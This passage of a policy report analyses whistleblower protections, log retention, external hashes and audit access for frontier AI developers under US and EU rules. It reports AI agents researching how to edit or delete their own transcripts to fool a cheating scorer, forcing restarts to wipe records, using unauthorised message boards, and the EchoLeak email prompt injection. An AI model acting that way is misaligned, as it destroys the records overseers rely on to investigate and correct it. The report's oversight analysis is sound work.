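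Sayidali and colleagues say that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and name New York as the exception. Illinois seems to be another. Its general whistleblower act already protects employees who in good faith tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they don't predict more than 50 casualties.

### The European Union's code and reporting tool

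The EU AI Act's safety rules apply to developers that use at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model they offer in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office exempts them. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. A code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. Meta declined to sign the code, so it must show in another way that it complies with the rules.

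Signatories must track and report serious incidents. They must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10, and other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify as a cybersecurity breach even if it hurt no one. Signatories must explain the chain of events and the root cause in their reports, which they can do only if they have kept usable logs. They must keep the incident documentation for at least five years.

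The code also requires signatories to keep records even when nothing has gone wrong. They must keep a detailed description of their model evaluations and the results for 10 years after the model goes on the market, in case the AI Office requests it. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. This is much closer to the drug industry's approach than anything in the American AI laws. But a company can still keep the description and delete the raw transcripts, so an official may be unable to check whether the description is accurate.

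Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives competent authorities information about serious risks from their models, if that person learned the information through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. Because the promise refers to "any person", it includes contractors. Signatories also promise to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. People can report to the AI Office through its online tool.

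A promise in a code protects a dismissed worker less than a right to sue does. According to the timetable Kodama and Chen set out in January 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. Workers whose contracts fall under EU law could then use the directive's presumption of retaliation, but an evaluator on a California contract generally could not, even if the model is sold in Paris.

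The EU's fines can also be much larger. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A $1 million fine would barely affect a company of that size.

### The federal bills

Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law specifically for private-sector AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them on 20 August 2026.

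| Proposal | Form | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Separate bill | Protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Grassley–Coons amendment | Addition to the defence bill | Nearly identical, but also covers contractors |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of a wider AI law | Includes its own whistleblower protections |

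Grassley's bill would let an employee report a dangerous model without identifying a law the company had broken. It would also protect reports made inside the company, make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers, and keep their claims out of forced arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, consider it the strongest of the three. They acknowledge that the text does not settle whether cancelling an employee's shares would count as retaliation, which matters because much of the industry's pay is in shares.

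Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations, the San Francisco Public Press reported. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer. A defence contract could therefore remove some duties for the work it covers.

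### A contractor finds missing results

Suppose a self-employed contractor runs 20 safety evaluations of a model for a large frontier developer, and the model does badly in three. The contractor later sees that the document managers used to decide on the model's release lists only the 17 good results. Under its retention schedule, the company will delete the evaluation files in 30 days, and nobody outside the company knows about them.

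The omission is not automatically illegal. It would probably violate California's SB 53 if the company's framework promised that managers would review all such results before a release, and it might if the published summary gave a materially misleading picture of a catastrophic risk. If the three tests concerned a lesser problem, such as rude answers to customers, SB 53 would probably not apply. The table assumes that the tests revealed a serious danger and that every law described above has taken effect.

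| Where the contractor works | Is the contractor protected? | Must the company keep the files under an AI law? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | No |
| New York | Probably, under Section 740 | No |
| Illinois | Uncertain, because the protections are for employees | No |
| EU | Yes, for reporting a breach of the AI Act | It must keep a description of the results, but perhaps not the raw files |
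| A state with no relevant law | No AI-specific protection | No |

In California, the contractor's best argument for whistleblower protection is that they are legally an employee. The state's labour code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. Safety evaluation is arguably part of an AI developer's usual business. The Institute for Law & AI also thinks that people who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court to treat them as employees. But the labour code has exceptions, and the contractor would find out whether they were protected only after reporting. Someone employed by a separate testing firm would have an even harder case against the developer.

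A contractor in California can write to the state's Attorney General, but the developer could then end the contract. In New York, a contractor who reasonably feared that a supervisor would destroy relevant files could go straight to a public body and be protected. California's weaker position for contractors matters because so many AI companies are based there.

In the United States, the deletion would be lawful by default if the schedule is genuine and nobody expects a dispute. The five-year rule would have required the company to keep the three results if managers had redacted them in the published report, but it does not apply because managers left them out.

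Laws that are not specific to AI could change that answer within the 30 days. If the contractor sent a dated message naming the three tests and saying the release may have broken the law, the company could have to issue a legal hold. A manager who then deleted the files to obstruct a federal investigation could be committing a crime under Section 1519. That section would not normally cover a purely Californian investigation.

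A message to the company might lead someone to save the files or to delete them sooner. Writing only to the Attorney General would not alert the company, but under SB 53 such a report does not require the company to keep its records. An official would have to read the report, understand what the tests were and demand that the company preserve the files before the 30 days ran out.

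## Which rules oversight of AI companies needs

The contractor's evidence could disappear because no American AI law requires a developer to keep its test results. A rule requiring this would protect the results whether or not anyone had complained.

### A list of records every developer must keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information an investigator needs to work out why an AI agent caused harm. The cause may be how the developer built the agent, something the agent encountered while working, or a misunderstanding of the task. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs the agent's instructions, the material it read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each one. Rerunning the event also requires the exact model version and settings.

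One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the flaw but did not show whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Those failures may need different repairs, and an investigator would need the logs to tell which one occurred.

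Besides what such logs show about a model's actions, outsiders need to know what the company did, and the cases in earlier sections suggest which records would show that.

| Record | What each entry should contain | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with the date, model version, settings and location of the transcript | Whether the contractor ran 17 tests or 20 |
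| Release decisions | The evidence considered, who approved the release, any objection and the reply to it | Whether the person who approved the launch had seen the engineer's failed test |
| Internal use of models | Which model, from what date, for what work, and with access to which systems | Which systems an official could ask about |
| Incidents | The first alert, who read it, what they did and when | Why OpenAI's leaders did not know in early July what responders had found in June |
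| Changes to models | New training data, training methods and connecting software in each version | Whether a recent update caused a failure |

Ezell and colleagues propose keeping evaluation results and change logs. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically. In May 2026 it published a report on 44 cases in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some had tried to hide what they had done.

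Freedman and Hadfield (2026), the head of the policy organisation Fathom and a professor of AI governance, argue that the public knows about that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim is overstated for the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had announced itself. The argument is much stronger for incidents that affect no one outside the company, which a compulsory log would also cover.

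The evidence for recording objections to a release is weaker. Recording them would have helped in several older cases, but the Federal Reserve study suggests that junior staff may object less if outsiders will read what they say. A plausible but untested way to reduce this effect is for the company to require everyone who ran a safety test to write either an objection or "none" before a release, so that answering would not single anyone out.

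Staff may also write less in general. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) warns that employees who expect outsiders to read their communications may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. The list above limits this risk because it excludes ordinary chats and mainly covers facts that a well-run company would record anyway.

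### How long to keep them

Suppose an agent misbehaves for 60 days before anyone notices, and the company stops deleting logs 10 days later. If logs were kept for 30 days, then by the formula given earlier the first 60 + 10 − 30 = 40 days of activity are lost, whereas keeping them for 90 days would have preserved all of it with 20 days to spare.

The 30-day period in the example is realistic. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. They recommend a similar system, in which the company extends the default period if an investigation requires it. In the example, though, an extension on day 70 would save only the previous 30 days of logs. Their other suggestion avoids this problem by having companies keep logs for longer from the start when agents do riskier work,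 such as making purchases through a user's accounts.

Ezell and colleagues do not say how long the default period should be. For test transcripts and the logs of internal agents, the minimum could be based on annual audits, like those Illinois will require. If an auditor reviews the past 12 months and needs three more to finish, companies must keep records from the first day of that period for 15 months. The entries in the table are much shorter and contain little about customers, so companies could keep them for five years, as state laws already require for redacted text.

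Transcripts are cheap to store. At the price used earlier for model weights, about $25 per terabyte a month, storing 1,300 transcripts of 3 million tokens each would cost about 40 cents a month. Reviewing them is expensive, but that cost arises only when someone investigates. The computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation came to $400,000, which is under 0.1% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a company a large frontier developer.

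Companies could afford to store customers' chats too. A billion chats a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would add about 4 terabytes of text a day, and storing a full year of them would cost less than $40,000 a month before backups and security. The serious objection is privacy, which was also at issue in the dispute over ChatGPT logs. Requiring companies to keep everyone's chats for 15 months would be hard to justify for a few investigations. A better compromise is to require them to keep chats for a short period by default, and longer if a monitor flags them.

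Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for these agreements could reduce misuse. A developer's own tests and internal agents need no such exception.

### Stopping deletion automatically

The Alaska Airlines and Google cases show how much evidence can disappear when companies rely on individual employees to stop its deletion. An AI company could instead program its systems to suspend deletion automatically after certain events, such as a serious security alert, an incident it must report to the government, a formal safety complaint or an official's request.

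OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why it matters which event triggers a hold on deleting records. If OpenAI had kept its agents' logs for 30 days, a hold that began on 20 July, when staff found the Hugging Face credentials, would have saved logs back to 20 June. A hold triggered by the security alert of 27 June would have saved them back to 28 May. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, so the extra 23 days of logs could have helped to show how the behaviour developed.

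Many alerts are false alarms, but an unnecessary hold does little harm if it covers only the systems involved. The company could lift it after 90 days, for example, once someone had recorded why there was no incident. If an official requested the hold, the company should need that official's consent to lift it.

### Hashes and copies held outside the company

An AI company has to protect its logs from its models as well as from its managers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them for signs of cheating. Some tried to force a restart of their environment, which would have wiped their recent activity from the record. The researchers saw no successful attempt by 13 July but could not rule one out. A company should therefore copy logs,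 as they are written, to a system that its agents cannot reach.

Depositing a daily hash with a regulator would then expose later changes, but a hash cannot restore a deleted file. For the short records in the table, a full copy outside the company would be more useful, and the custodian should check that the copy opens, given what happened to the Theranos database.

Copies of records kept outside the company give thieves another target. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that public companies suffered through third parties between 2000 and 2020. The custodian could hold an encrypted copy while the regulator held the key, so that a thief would have to break into both. Full transcripts, which may contain working attack methods, could stay at the company, with only their hashes stored outside.

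### Access for assessors

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence that an outside reviewer might use into four groups.

| Type | Examples | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Public to medium |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails | Low to medium |
| Operational | Staff interviews, internal messages | Low to high |
| Technical | Evaluation results, system logs | Mostly high |

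They then describe three possible reviews. The most basic uses only structural evidence, so the reviewer could read the board's minutes but not the result of the engineer's failed test. The middle option adds procedural documents and staff interviews, which might reveal that the test existed. Only the most comprehensive option includes evaluation results. A company could therefore satisfy a law that required only "a review" without the reviewer seeing the most important evidence.

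Homewood and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries use to protect secrets, such as reading rooms, a log of every file a reviewer opens, and limits on what each reviewer may see. They suggest hiring a firm that sells the company nothing else, to make a lenient review less likely. A company could also pair an accounting firm, which knows how to audit, with an evaluation group that understands the models.

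These precautions leave open who decides what the assessor may examine. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates and added one of the seven questions. The researchers could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves. If they had been entitled to choose their own sample from the start, they might not have had to ask repeatedly for missing transcripts.

Several groups want to make outside scrutiny compulsory:

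- In July 2026 six members of the House of Representatives from both parties proposed independent security audits by auditors whom the Department of Commerce would accredit, Reuters (2026) reported.
- In September ARI (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and other organisations urged the Senate to require independent audits. Their letter argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".
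- Two policy experts, Arnold and Llerena, proposed a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and compel documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams. It could also work with outside experts such as METR.
- Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce to run evaluations, with government power to block dangerous models. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

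An accredited auditor would be more independent than one a company picks freely, but accreditation does not give the auditor access to anything. The law should also let the auditor choose samples, extend the review period if earlier warnings come to light, and interview staff without the company approving each name. If the company wants to remove something from the published findings because it is secret, an independent person should decide whether it really is. Only the proposal by Arnold and Llerena directly addresses companies that refuse to cooperate.

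### What voluntary arrangements do better

Legally compelling a company to cooperate also has disadvantages. A company facing a demand from a government investigator is more likely to send lawyers to every interview and hand over only what the law requires. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed terms with the researchers on 29 July, nine days after it discovered its role in the attack, and they started work that evening. It later raised the limit on how much text their AI agents could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off safety filters that had blocked their analysis. Few statutes would have anticipated that the researchers would need either change.

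Much of what outsiders know about frontier models' misbehaviour comes from cooperation of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its May report. Methods for testing models also change quickly, so a detailed legal procedure could soon be out of date.

Voluntary access fails when the company has most to hide, so a sensible law would set a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more. METR suggests that a narrow early inquiry could establish the basic facts while a full investigation takes weeks or months. The early inquiry could often be voluntary, as long as an official could step in if the company refused access or limited it too much.

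### What a whistleblower may report

Three proposals for AI whistleblower law largely agree. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, set out best practice for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* appeared while California was debating SB 53. Beri and Baker drew ten recommendations from their 30 cases.

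Ganz and Koch, like the Institute for Law & AI, propose protecting people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if the company has broken no law. The institute gives the example of a model that provides excellent guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover help with conventional explosives, so an employee who reported the model would probably have to point to a breach of the law to be protected.

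"Substantial" is arguably vague, but a threshold of 50 casualties is also hard to apply, because an engineer who sees a model explain how to make a bomb cannot know how many people will use the advice. Illinois's general whistleblower law and the law for federal employees already use the broader phrase, so judges would have existing law to draw on. Ganz and Koch would also require a reasonable belief, meaning one that a person with similar expertise could hold in the same circumstances. This standard would protect employees who make honest mistakes without protecting wild guesses.

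A danger standard also needs a matching rule on trade secrets. The federal immunity for disclosing them to officials covers only reports of a suspected legal violation. An engineer who reported a lawful but dangerous model might keep their job but still face a trade-secret claim. Ganz and Koch would give whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for any protected report.

### Who needs protection, and from what

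Ganz and Koch would protect contractors, former staff, job applicants, board members and outside evaluators as well as employees. The Institute for Law & AI also argues for including independent testers, because they are likely to notice new risks. Protection should also cover "duty speech", or reports made as part of someone's job. Otherwise a company could argue that an engineer who reported a failed test was only doing assigned work and was not a whistleblower.

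Both proposals would make secrecy clauses unenforceable against protected reports. The institute recommends stating that no agreement can waive these rights, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already does for reports of fraud. This would apply only to reports through protected routes, so it would not let employees publish secrets or take them to a competitor. Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting disclosures to the public, which they say would be unprecedented in the United States.

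Compensation for dismissed whistleblowers has to reflect how AI companies pay people. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Back pay that covered only salary would leave out roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Ganz and Koch would explicitly include lost equity. Because a dismissal can also end a visa, they would let foreign workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their report.

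They would also presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but under the presumption OpenAI would have had to prove its reason if the law protected her complaints. An employee who expected to be fired might file a report to gain this advantage, but the company could rebut the claim with dated evidence that it had decided on the dismissal before the report.

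### Anonymity, rewards and the office that receives reports

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a whistleblower programme. They want large rewards for whistleblowers and sanctions high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. They would ban retaliation and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence. They would also allow anonymous tips and require the office that receives them to protect identities against hackers. The office should have enough staff and funding to process its tips. It should also publicise the programme, build trust by showing that it works, and perhaps advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

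There is limited evidence that anonymity helps whistleblowers. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought it, and two of those were later identified. Beri and Baker suspect that famous cases understate the demand for anonymity, since people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. A report's details may identify its author anyway, so anonymity should supplement legal protection, not replace it.

Evidence from other industries is much stronger for rewards, but current AI fines are too small to support them. The $300,000 maximum calculated earlier is about one year's equity for the median Anthropic engineer in Ganz and Koch's figures. Ganz and Koch propose no reward scheme, but setting fines as a proportion of revenue, as they recommend, would make one workable. Some people fear that payment would weaken moral motives, and Beri and Baker report that experiments on this have produced conflicting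 results. They suggest that people already paid to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, might not need the same reward. They also advise phasing in such a scheme, because companies could use a very generous one as a reason to resist audits.

The Institute for Law & AI wants a single government office or hotline, experienced in handling sensitive security information, to receive whistleblowers' reports. Companies that worry about trade secrets might accept broader whistleblower protection if it covered only reports made there. But a single office could fail to act on reports, as the SEC did with Madoff, and whistleblowers would then have no other protected channel. Ganz and Koch would also protect reports to the Attorney General, relevant agencies and members of Congress. They want recipients to have ready access to technical expertise, acknowledge each report within a set period, and publish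 figures on what happened to the reports.

Even a good office will miss some violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Three loyal managers could keep a violation secret more easily than 300 engineers could. If they did, compulsory records would still leave some evidence, unless the managers falsified them.

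### How a report and a record would work together

Suppose all these rules had applied to the contractor whose three bad results managers left out. The files will be deleted in 30 days.

1. On day 1 the contractor tells the office the names and dates of the three tests. The contractor sends no documents, so no trade secrets leave the company except what the message itself contains.
2. By day 3 someone with technical training has read the report. The office orders the company to preserve all safety evaluations from the past year, without mentioning the three tests.
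3. The company's software stops deleting those files, and the office sends an assessor.
4. The assessor asks for the required list of evaluations and checks it against the hashes the company deposited at the time. The list has 20 entries, while the record of the release decision mentions 17.
5. The assessor reads the three missing transcripts, reruns the tests on the saved model and asks the people who prepared the release document why they left them out.

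If the company had never logged the three tests, the hashes would match an incomplete list. The contractor's report would then be the only sign that something was missing, and the assessor would look for other traces of the tests, such as the computing time they used or the contractor's invoices.

A preservation order could also expose the contractor, because the company might guess that someone had complained. The office could make this less likely by sending similar orders at random. If it sent ten a year and only two followed a report, a company that received one would have little reason to look for a whistleblower.

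This arrangement also limits the damage from mistaken reports. If the contractor was wrong because managers had reviewed all 20 results elsewhere, the company would only have stored some files for longer and spent a few days with an assessor. The office can therefore order preservation on fairly weak evidence, but should need much stronger evidence before it fines the company or delays a release.

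### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the main measures by the quality of the evidence that they work, starting with the strongest.

| Measure | Best evidence | Evidence from AI companies or systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewards | Studies comparing places or companies with stronger and weaker incentives | None |
| 2. Fixed retention and automatic holds | Many documented losses in aviation and litigation, and simple arithmetic | Little |
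| 3. Hashes held outside | Experiments that tampered with logs | Yes, mostly on simulated agent logs |
| 4. Complete records and wider access for assessors | The Hugging Face investigation, in which more data corrected earlier findings | Yes, but from one cooperative company |
| 5. Void secrecy clauses and wider coverage | OpenAI's exit agreements and SEC enforcement cases | Yes, on the problem but not the remedy |
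| 6. A danger standard | Existing laws in other fields | None |
| 7. An expert recipient and a federal investigator | The SEC's failure over Madoff and the NTSB's record | None |
| 8. Anonymity and recorded objections | Mixed or sparse | Little |

The arguments for rewards, the danger standard, the expert recipient, the federal investigator and keeping full copies of records outside the company rest only on analogy with other fields. The analogy is weakest for rewards, despite the good studies, because AI engineers have far more to lose than most employees and AI laws have produced no large fines to fund the rewards.

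Retention rules come second in the table but are the most urgent, because legislators can add whistleblower rewards or widen a definition later but cannot recover logs that companies have already deleted. Retention rules also need no new agency and no agreement on what counts as a danger.
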